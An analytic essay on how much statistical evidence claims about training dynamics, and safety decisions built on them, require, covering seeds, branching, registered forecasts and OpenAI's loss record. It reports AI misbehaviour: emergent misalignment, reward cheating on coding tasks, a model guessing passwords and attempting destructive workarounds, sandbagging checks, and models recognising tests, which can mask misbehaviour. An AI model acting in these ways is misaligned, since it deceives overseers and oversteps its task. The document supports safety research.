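Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured how the number of questions used to score alignment affects comparisons between runs. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned, since such a pair might reveal a less harmful way of learning the task. On the 24 original questions, the largest gap in alignment within such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 or 320 questions, it was 1.5 to 4.1 points.

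Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of the 24 questions, but the large gap persisted because repeated answers don't show how the model would respond to other questions. Many apparent differences between runs in this field may therefore come from the choice of questions. The runs differed in their schedules as well as their seeds, so the experiment doesn't isolate the variation between runs that differ only in seed.

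There is good evidence that models can misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found this again in three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice, which each gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of 1,344 test samples. It is still unclear whether a sharp internal transition reliably accompanies the misbehaviour. A fair retest would repeat the original first phase with many seeds, then compare the step where the spike occurs with the step where misbehaviour begins in each run.

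### Why the claims ran into trouble

Each of the four main causes calls for a different check, and new seeds would have exposed only one of them.

| Cause | Claim affected | Effect of adding seeds | Check that addresses the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few seeds | Brackets save 33% of training tokens | Would show gains and losses | Repeat both the treated model and the baseline |
| One architecture | Networks fit and then compress | None; 50 runs already agreed | Change the activation function and the estimator |
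| Confounded dataset | Recovery from misalignment lasts | None; every run would use the same answers | Match the datasets on length and other surface features |
| Two valid descriptions | Networks combine group elements by one particular algorithm | Little; both accounts fit many of the same measurements | Find a prediction on which the accounts differ |

The causes often occur together. The compression claim also depended on how researchers chose the bins, and in ReLU networks the initial weights determined whether compression appeared. Work on emergent misalignment combines a confounded dataset with few seeds and few test questions. Ootani's mistaken conclusions about grokking came from unlucky seeds and a badly chosen setting.

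Additional seeds take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to look for the other causes first. Comparing the average length of safe and risky answers takes a few minutes and no training. Recalculating the information with different bins requires only the networks' saved activations. Testing another activation function requires new runs, but even a few would have been more informative than another 50 tanh networks.

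## What can be learned from a training run that cannot be repeated

Developers usually train their largest models only once, so nobody can check a claim about such a model by retraining it with new seeds. Researchers can still prove that something happened in that run. Whether it will happen again in the next run depends on how much runs differ, which researchers cannot learn from a single run.

### The case for studying one run closely

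Psychologists have had a similar dispute about experiments on people. In *Small Is Beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend designs that test each of a few participants many times. They argue that larger samples don't make up for weak theories, poor measurement or poor control of error. In their simulated response-time experiment, the design with few participants had more power than the one with many, and its results were easier to interpret.

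Much of this carries over to training. Closely spaced measurements of one run can reveal a jump that an average over many runs would hide. But Smith and Little's defense of small samples does not extend to a sample of one, because they treat each participant as a replication of the whole experiment, and studies of this kind usually have several participants.

A large effect in a single run is mainly evidence about that run. If a score rises by far more than the measurement error, it really rose. How well the rise predicts the next run depends on its size relative to the between-run standard deviation, s. Suppose a behaviour has its onset at step 5,000 in a model's only run. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of s√2, so if onsets are normally distributed, the next one has a 95% chance of falling within 2.8s of step 5,000. A prediction based on the exact average over all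 possible runs would still need a margin of 2.0s either way. One run is therefore a fairly good guide to the next if s is known.

Estimating s from smaller models, the obvious source, can be badly misleading. For example, in van der Wal and colleagues' Pythia runs, the timing of the first change of state hardly varied at 160 million parameters but varied widely at 410 million.

Dense measurement is most useful for predicting the rest of the same run. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's own intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, finished models at predicting what it would finally memorise. Checkpoints from one run share a history, so they don't count as independent runs, but that shared history is an advantage for this kind of prediction. The predictions are still too weak to identify which particular sequences a large model will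 memorise, and *Position* lists this as an open problem.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI has to explain how training produces a model's behaviour. They propose judging progress by three abilities, each harder than the last: predicting a property before a run finishes, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces chosen properties. They add that someone could have all three abilities, for example by fitting a curve to past runs, without understanding why their methods work.

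A single training run can contradict a prediction, and a comparison within that run can test an intervention. But one success is not enough to show that a training design works reliably, because it barely constrains the success rate.

Biderman and colleagues also describe researchers confusing the two kinds of claim in data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate how much each example affected this particular model, while others estimate the effect it would have if somebody shuffled the data and retrained. The results can differ because examples seen late in training have more influence. A harmful document in the last batches might explain much of one model's behaviour, yet matter little on average over reshuffled runs. Someone investigating an incident needs the estimate for the actual run, but a developer choosing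 data for the next model needs the average.

### Branches from a shared checkpoint

A researcher can copy a checkpoint, intervene on one copy and continue training both. This produces two runs that are identical up to the intervention, like Speck and Shepard's. Some interventions can be studied without further training, as when Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention patterns into a checkpoint. Such experiments give strong evidence about causes in one run, but another run might respond differently.

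Researchers can also use branching to estimate how much runs vary, by continuing several copies of a run from the same point with different data orders. This estimate is too low because it leaves out variance from differences that arise before the branch point. If those differences account for three quarters of the variance between full runs, the standard deviation among branches is half that among full runs. By the formula that Bouthillier and colleagues used for runs with a shared source of randomness, 20 such branches estimate the design's average no better than 1.3 independent runs would.

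Five branches started 80% of the way through training use as much compute as one full repeat. Branching earlier takes more compute per branch but leaves more of the run free to vary.

Branching a run at several points can show when an outcome was settled. Suppose five of ten branches from step 2,000 acquire a skill, and all ten branches from step 4,000 do. Something between those steps probably made the skill much more likely in this run. A fresh run might reach that point at a different step or not at all.

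### Small runs and partial restarts

Another substitute is to train many small models and extrapolate to the large one. This works best for loss, which Biderman and colleagues call a notable exception to the field's general lack of prediction. Labs fit a curve to small models' losses and use it to forecast a large model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Aoyama and colleagues had similar success with a formula that predicts when induction heads form.

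Extrapolation magnifies errors. Suppose a researcher trains one model at each of five computing budgets, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range, and fits a straight line to a score with between-run standard deviation s. The standard error of the line is about 0.8s at the largest budget, 2s at 100 times that budget, and 4.5s at a million times that budget. These figures assume that the line stays straight, which the small runs can't confirm.

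The bias is worst for skills that small models never acquire, because a curve can't be extrapolated usefully from scores that are all zero. A change that helps only large models will also look worthless when tested on small ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, with multiple seeds. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data had cut the computation needed for a given benchmark performance 12-fold, and better recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Frontier models use millions of times more computation, so the relative gains from data and recipes could be quite different for them.

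Partial reinitialisation keeps most of a large model and retrains the rest from random weights, as Zhao and colleagues did with the final layers of Qwen2.5. It can reveal variation between runs in models that are too expensive to retrain in full. But every copy shares the same earlier layers, so the results leave out the variation those layers would have contributed. The new layers also start inside a network that already works, so they may vary more or less than they would if the whole model were trained from scratch.

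### Forecasts registered before training

When researchers can afford only one run, they can make it confirmatory by writing down a forecast before training. Small models can serve as the exploratory runs. Testing a forecast is the best use of a run that nobody will repeat, because the forecast is a claim about that single run.

A correct forecast is stronger evidence for a theory when the outcome would have been surprising if the theory were wrong. Suppose a theory gives a 90% chance that a behaviour will appear between 2 and 3 billion tokens, while the rival view gives a 10% chance. If the behaviour appears in that window, the odds in favour of the theory rise ninefold. If the forecast had been only that the behaviour would appear at some point, with a 99% chance under the theory and 90% under the rival view, a correct forecast would raise the odds by only a tenth.

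Biderman and colleagues illustrate the power of a specific forecast with an orchid whose nectar spur was nearly 30 centimetres long. In 1862 Darwin predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a proboscis long enough to reach the nectar, and more than four decades later somebody found one. Hardly anyone without Darwin's theory would have expected such an insect.

Their main example from AI is less clear-cut. The Pythia team predicted that models would be more likely to memorise data seen later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with refined methods found the predicted effect. Biderman and colleagues present this as good scientific practice, and it may be. But if researchers refine their methods only after disappointing results, false predictions will eventually pass too. Researchers need to make a new prediction for the refined test and specify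 in advance what result would count as failure.

Developers can also make a forecast come true. According to Biderman and colleagues, labs compare the loss early in a run with the predicted curve to catch problems. If a lab repairs or abandons runs that stray from the curve, its finished runs will match its forecasts unusually well. A register of forecasts should therefore include abandoned runs and record any changes made during training.

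### OpenAI's loss record

Nobody can repeat a developer's whole series of models either. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models and proposed loss as a measure that could inform shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted 13 of these losses against the models' release dates and fitted a line with one bend. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model.

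OpenAI measured 13 of its own base models (models before any later training) on the same held-out sample of its code. Each model is one data point, however many tokens the sample contains, so only 13 points determine the fitted line's four adjustable numbers: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. Successive models also share staff, code and data, so the points are no more independent than the checkpoints of a run. Because all 13 models come from one company, together they count as a single observation for a claim about how AI developers progress in general.

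Differences between random seeds are unlikely to explain the drop in loss. At the fitted rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and mid-November 2026. That is about ten times the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, if large models vary as little across seeds as the small ones in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

The ratio of 7.1 is much less certain than the fall itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the earlier rate, is so small. With the recent rate held at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and an earlier rate of 0.016 gives a ratio of about 10. The difference between the two rates changes much less,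 from 0.12 to 0.14 a year.

A straight line also describes the earlier period poorly. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and 0.91 for GPT-4, released in early 2023. That one step is as large as the fall METR's line shows for the whole period up to 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The record looks more like a drop, a plateau and another drop than two steady trends.

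That shape fits the explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. gw proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. If this is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Over the four years from late 2022, METR's two lines fall by about 0.19 in total, or 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate.

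Model size complicates the comparison too. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore returned scores to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may also be a problem. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token of a model that predicts the code equally well will rise from 0.91 to 0.96. Without a correction, this would hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the later fall look faster. The tokenizer change would not explain the fall after GPT-5.2 unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole graph may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small.

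Patel and Han's experiments suggest that better data could also explain some of the fall. If newer training sets contain more code like OpenAI's own, the loss on this sample would fall faster than the loss on other text. Testing each explanation requires different evidence.

| Explanation for the faster fall | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Lasting acceleration in research | The loss keeps falling at about 0.16 a year over several more models |
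| Catching up after a stall | The fall slows to about 0.05 a year or less |
| Larger models | The fall shrinks when models are compared at equal training computation |
| Training data closer to the test | The fall is smaller on text unlike OpenAI's code |
| A new tokenizer | The earlier fall looks steeper when loss is counted per character |
| Shorter delays before release | The bend softens when models are dated by the end of pretraining |

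A second company's record helps a little. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR adds that the losses aren't directly comparable because the two companies used different datasets, and that part of the contrast may come from OpenAI's flat period, since Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026.

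Techkoll describes a METR research note that compared the loss record with two indexes of capability and found no matching break in either at that time. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that this can raise test results while the loss hardly changes. It calls this a possible explanation, and its research notes get less review than its reports. The explanation fits Kaplan's evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities considerably with almost no change in loss.

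The record is good evidence for Cotra and Denain's central claim that, on this sample of code, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster since early 2026. The evidence that the loss will keep falling at this rate is weak, but the next few models will test whether it does. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and a recent model reached 0.76. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 5 months at the recent rate, 15 months at the four-year average and almost 3 years at the earlier rate. "Transformative" is too vague to score, but the date when OpenAI reaches 0.70 would make a good registered forecast if the forecast specified the test sample, the tokenizer and whether internal models count.

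## How much evidence a safety decision needs

The next few models will show whether OpenAI's loss keeps falling, but developers often have to decide before such evidence arrives. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on the decision. A hint from one run can be a good reason to add a safety test, but dropping a test requires much stronger evidence.

### When to act on an uncertain claim

Suppose a claim has probability p of being true. Let A be the cost of acting on it when it is false, and N the cost of not acting on it when it is true, both measured against the right choice. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and not acting has an expected cost of p × N. Acting is cheaper when

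p > A/(A + N).

Suppose a measurement in one run suggests that a dangerous ability has begun to form. An unnecessary evaluation would waste a day's work, and failing to notice the ability would be 50 times as bad. The developer should run the extra evaluation if the probability that the ability has begun to form exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the evaluation would detect the ability only half the time, running it prevents only half the loss, and the threshold rises to about 4%.

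Suppose the developer claims that nothing changes between known transitions and wants to evaluate the model only at those transitions. Skipping the other evaluations incurs a loss of 50 if the claim is false, and running them incurs a loss of 1 if it is true. Skipping them therefore has the lower expected loss only if the probability that the claim is true is above 50/51, or about 98%.

The customary significance threshold of 0.05 matches neither figure, because it ignores the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose an effect has a 10% chance of being real before an experiment with 31% power, as with five runs per design in the smeared-key example. A significant result raises that chance to about 41%, which is more than enough to justify an extra evaluation but far too low to justify skipping one. A non-significant result lowers it only to 7.5%, so the extra evaluation is still worth running.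 Even with 80% power, a non-significant result would leave a 2.3% chance that the effect is real.

### How many runs it takes to reach 98%

To turn a record of runs into a probability, the developer needs a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the first run. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes in n runs, the probability that the next run succeeds is then

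(s + 1)/(n + 2).

For the claim about skipping evaluations, a success is a run in which frequent testing found no dangerous change between the known transitions. Five successes in five runs give an estimate of 6/7, or 86%. This estimate averages over all the success rates that remain plausible, so it is higher than the 95% lower bound of 55% from the same runs.

Reaching 50/51 takes 49 successes in 49 runs. A single failure raises the requirement to 99 successes in 100 runs. In general, if wrongly skipping evaluations is R times as bad as running them unnecessarily, the developer needs R − 1 runs without a failure. When R is 1,000, that means 999 runs, so a count of successful runs can't support skipping evaluations when the stakes are very high.

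The number of runs required depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to success rates near 0 and 100%, reduces it from 49 to 25. Both calculations assume that the next run resembles the earlier ones. If the next model is much larger or has different training data, even 49 successes may be little evidence about it.

### What developers and regulators ask for

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the policies of twelve companies, which typically provide for evaluating models during training as well as before and after deployment.

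The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a lower standard for tests during training than for tests before release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by measures such as training compute, time or stage of development. Depending on the results, they examine the model more closely or carry out a full risk assessment.

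Signatories to the Code must complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market. The evaluations in it must be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The Code's appendix on evaluations also calls for enough computing power to repeat tests, but it doesn't specify a number of training runs. That omission is reasonable when the question is whether one particular model is safe, because the developer can test that model directly.

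Variation between runs matters when a developer wants to apply evidence from one model to another. Under the Code, a new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model if it scores no higher on light benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty, but does not need independent external evaluators for such a model. A second training run of the same design could easily seem to qualify.

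Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that a safety-trained model's pretraining run strongly affects which harmful requests it refuses. A retrained model therefore needs its own refusal tests, even if the developer changed only the seed. The largest models in the study had a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

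For several threats, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, partly because AI systems might by then be able to manipulate the evidence. The policy doesn't specify a number of training runs for either standard.

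Some safety arguments do not depend on claims about training dynamics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's list of acceptable grounds for believing that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One is that the model consistently applies human values in novel settings, which is hard to establish from any number of tests. Another is that the model lacks access to the channels it would need to cause harm, an argument that would hold even if every claim about the model's development were wrong.

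Developers also publish some evidence from checkpoints in system cards, which report a model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) mainly reports results for the final version. But it also tracks several behaviours through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. In one large family of coding tasks, the model cheated and gained a reward in about 0.06% of attempts, a rate that stayed roughly stable during training. The rate for earlier models was between 0.12% and 0.44%.

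The chart of these rates has 95% intervals, but each model comes from a single training run, so the intervals can't include variation between runs. Anthropic also cautions that the models were trained on different mixtures of tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

Several snapshots of one run still count as one run. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a check for sandbagging (deliberately poor performance on a test) in which Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots of Opus 4.6 and the final model. Including the partly trained snapshots might still reveal a behaviour that later training hid.

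Trends from one run may not carry over to another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in a stage of reinforcement learning and in more than 20% later. Anthropic measured a related behaviour, how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned, and found that the rate hardly rose during reinforcement learning. The two companies measured different behaviours in different models, so the results don't conflict, but neither trend is a safe forecast for the next model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators working within a company could test intermediate checkpoints themselves.

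### A standard for three uses

A training-dynamics claim can prompt further tests, help schedule evaluations, or support a claim that a model is safe. The table gives minimum requirements for each use. Entries marked P are new proposals, and the others cite a work that recommends or demonstrates the practice.

| Requirement | Prompting further tests | Scheduling evaluations during training | Supporting a claim that a model is safe |
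|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | One (P) | Five, with every run plotted (P) | Direct tests of the final model, plus R − 1 successful runs for any claim that relies on a pattern across runs (P) |
| Confirmatory tests | None (P) | One prediction, fixed in advance and tested in new runs (Li and Sreedhar) | A registered forecast for the actual run (P) and external evaluators (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) |
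| Metric checks | A look at the raw scores (P) | A second, continuous metric (Schaeffer and colleagues) and other thresholds and spacings (P) | The same checks (P), plus serious attempts to draw out hidden abilities (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) |
| Correction | A count of everything searched (P) | Benjamini–Hochberg for a list of candidates (Ha and colleagues) | Holm's procedure (Kim) or a single registered comparison (Speck and Shepard) |
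| Effect size | Larger than the measurement error (P) | The spread of onsets, in training steps (P) | The minimum detectable effect (Speck and Shepard) and an interval that excludes any harmful effect large enough to matter (P) |
| Method stability | One repeat on the same checkpoint (P) | A change larger than the differences between repeats (Makou and colleagues) | Agreement among at least 80% of defensible specifications (Mahale) |
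| Transfer across scale | None (P) | The same pattern at three or more sizes (P) | Direct tests at the size to be released (P) |

The standards in the first column are deliberately low. Anthropic's system card describes a case in which waiting for better evidence would have been a mistake. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, staff reading through attempts at computer tasks noticed that some tasks rewarded destructive actions. Some showed a login screen without supplying a password, so the model could earn reward by guessing common passwords. This observation came from part of one run, and it led the company to build a new evaluation and audit every task of this type.

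In the evaluation, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess login details in every test and attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of them. The audit found that about half of the computer-use tasks encouraged such behaviour or left room for it, and Anthropic temporarily removed those tasks from future runs. This evidence is too weak for a causal claim about this run, because every earlier Claude model in the comparison also tried to guess the login details every time. Anthropic didn't need to settle the cause before auditing the tasks.

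Earlier runs can show when to schedule extra evaluations. Suppose the onsets in five runs average step 5,000, with a standard deviation of 400 steps. If onsets are normally distributed, a range with a 95% chance of containing the next onset extends 3.0 standard deviations either side of the mean, from about step 3,800 to step 6,200. With three runs, the range would extend 5.0 standard deviations either side, and with ten runs, 2.4. Going from three runs to five narrows the range much more than going from five to ten, which is the reason for asking for five.

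These extra evaluations should supplement a regular schedule, because the next model may not follow the pattern. The regular evaluations also need to be close enough together to catch a short transition. In a run of 100,000 steps, a transition that takes up 5% of a logarithmic time axis might last from step 10,000 to about step 17,800. If the step count at each evaluation is a third higher than at the one before, two evaluations will usually fall within the transition. Covering steps 1,000 to 100,000 at this spacing takes 17 evaluations.

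A much sparser schedule could easily miss the transition as it happens. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set comprehensive assessments at intervals of a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of later improvements. If a developer applied the fourfold interval within a single run, it would have a 58% chance of running no evaluation during the transition just described, and would then notice the change only after it was complete. Under its current policy, Anthropic instead promises a risk report every three to six months.

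An automatic alarm could reduce the number of full evaluations, but a developer needs to know its error rates for the model it will monitor. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested several alarms at checkpoints from 24 fine-tuning runs, six for each of four models. It counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its measured rate of emergent misalignment exceeded 6%. One alarm flagged all 45 safe checkpoints of the Mistral model and none of the 8 dangerous checkpoints of the Qwen model. This alarm ranked both models' checkpoints almost perfectly by danger, so its failures came from a misplaced cut-off.

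Another alarm missed only 6% of dangerous checkpoints across the four models, but it missed half of Qwen's. Suppose a checkpoint has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the alarm is run, and the alarm doesn't go off. With the overall error rates, the chance falls to 0.7%, low enough to skip a full evaluation under the 2% rule. With Qwen's error rates, it falls only to about 5%, so the developer should still run the evaluation. Even Qwen's miss rate is very uncertain, because its 8 dangerous checkpoints came from at most three runs.

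Showing that a model is safe requires testing the final version, even when there is evidence about its development, and the tests must be large if the unsafe behaviour is rare. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 sessions. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate in sessions of that kind would still be 0.07%. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 sessions without the behaviour. Both figures assume independent sessions, which is optimistic because the audit used only about 2,100 scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of sessions.

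When bad behaviour falls over training, developers also need to check whether the model has become more likely to suspect it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it goes from suspecting a test in 2% of cases to 20%, the measured rate of misbehaviour will fall from 9.8% to 8.0%, although the model is no safer. Developers could compare only the cases in which the model shows no sign of suspicion, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

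Few developers will be able to supply R − 1 runs at full scale. Branches from a checkpoint and registered forecasts can partly replace them, but the developer should then treat the claim about training only as supporting evidence. The safety argument should still hold if that claim is false.

### Cost, delay and false precision

A developer needs 49 training runs only to justify skipping evaluations, and keeping the evaluations will almost always be cheaper than proving them unnecessary. Chang and colleagues cite ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours. At that rate, 49 runs would take 735,000 GPU-hours, and frontier models are far larger.

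A few repeats can be worthwhile for other purposes. In the models that Chang and colleagues tested, using three pretraining runs instead of one reduced the standard error of a dataset's average non-refusal rate from 3.44 to 1.99 percentage points. This would help a developer choose between datasets whose rates differ by a few points.

A better objection is that protective measures also have drawbacks, including delay. Near the 2% threshold, about 49 of every 50 extra evaluations will find nothing. According to Anthropic's policy, an earlier schedule of evaluations every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. A developer who responds to every weak signal could end up with worse tests.

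The low threshold also applies only to measures that do little harm if they prove unnecessary. If pausing a run unnecessarily would do 30 units of harm and failing to pause when necessary would do 50, the developer should pause only if the probability of danger exceeds 30/80, or about 38%. A suspicious measurement can therefore justify running a test today, but it can justify a pause only if the test supports it. Pausing may also do harm outside the company. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. People who disagree about that will estimate the harm of pausing differently and reach different decisions from the same evidence.

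The ratio of 50 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the cost of missing a dangerous change to within a factor of two, so a developer should try a range of ratios. If a missed change costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much as an evaluation, the threshold for an extra evaluation lies between 9% and 0.1%, and the threshold for skipping one lies between 91% and 99.9%. With a uniform prior, five successes in five runs give 86%, which is too low to justify skipping an evaluation anywhere in that range. Five successes would be enough only if a missed change cost no more than six evaluations.

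Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and the exact requirements in the table are open to the same criticism. A fixed number of runs could become outdated or encourage developers to do the minimum. A developer should be free to depart from the numbers if it publishes the losses and the prior behind its decision, so that outsiders can see whether they disagree with it about the evidence or about the stakes.

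### If dangerous behaviours form gradually

Some alignment researchers doubt that the behaviours that matter most for safety arise in transitions at all. An induction head depends on a few components, whereas a tendency to deceive might involve a large share of a model's weights. It could develop through a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes, which would add up to a much less distinct change. Finding a transition in a few attention heads would then reveal little about the tendency.

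This would make evaluations at suspected transitions less valuable, though a 2% chance of finding something could still justify them. It would weaken the case for skipping evaluations between transitions far more. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous behaviour would form gradually, and so change between transitions, the probability that nothing changes between them can't be above 70%. Observing abrupt transitions in other abilities, such as copying text, does little to raise that limit.

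A developer can run regular behavioural tests without knowing which view is right. A gradual increase may be easier to handle because the developer can extrapolate it, but the tests have to be large enough to detect the early stages. At a true rate of 1%, a test with 200 trials has a 13% chance of finding no cases, while a test with 1,000 trials would almost certainly find at least one.
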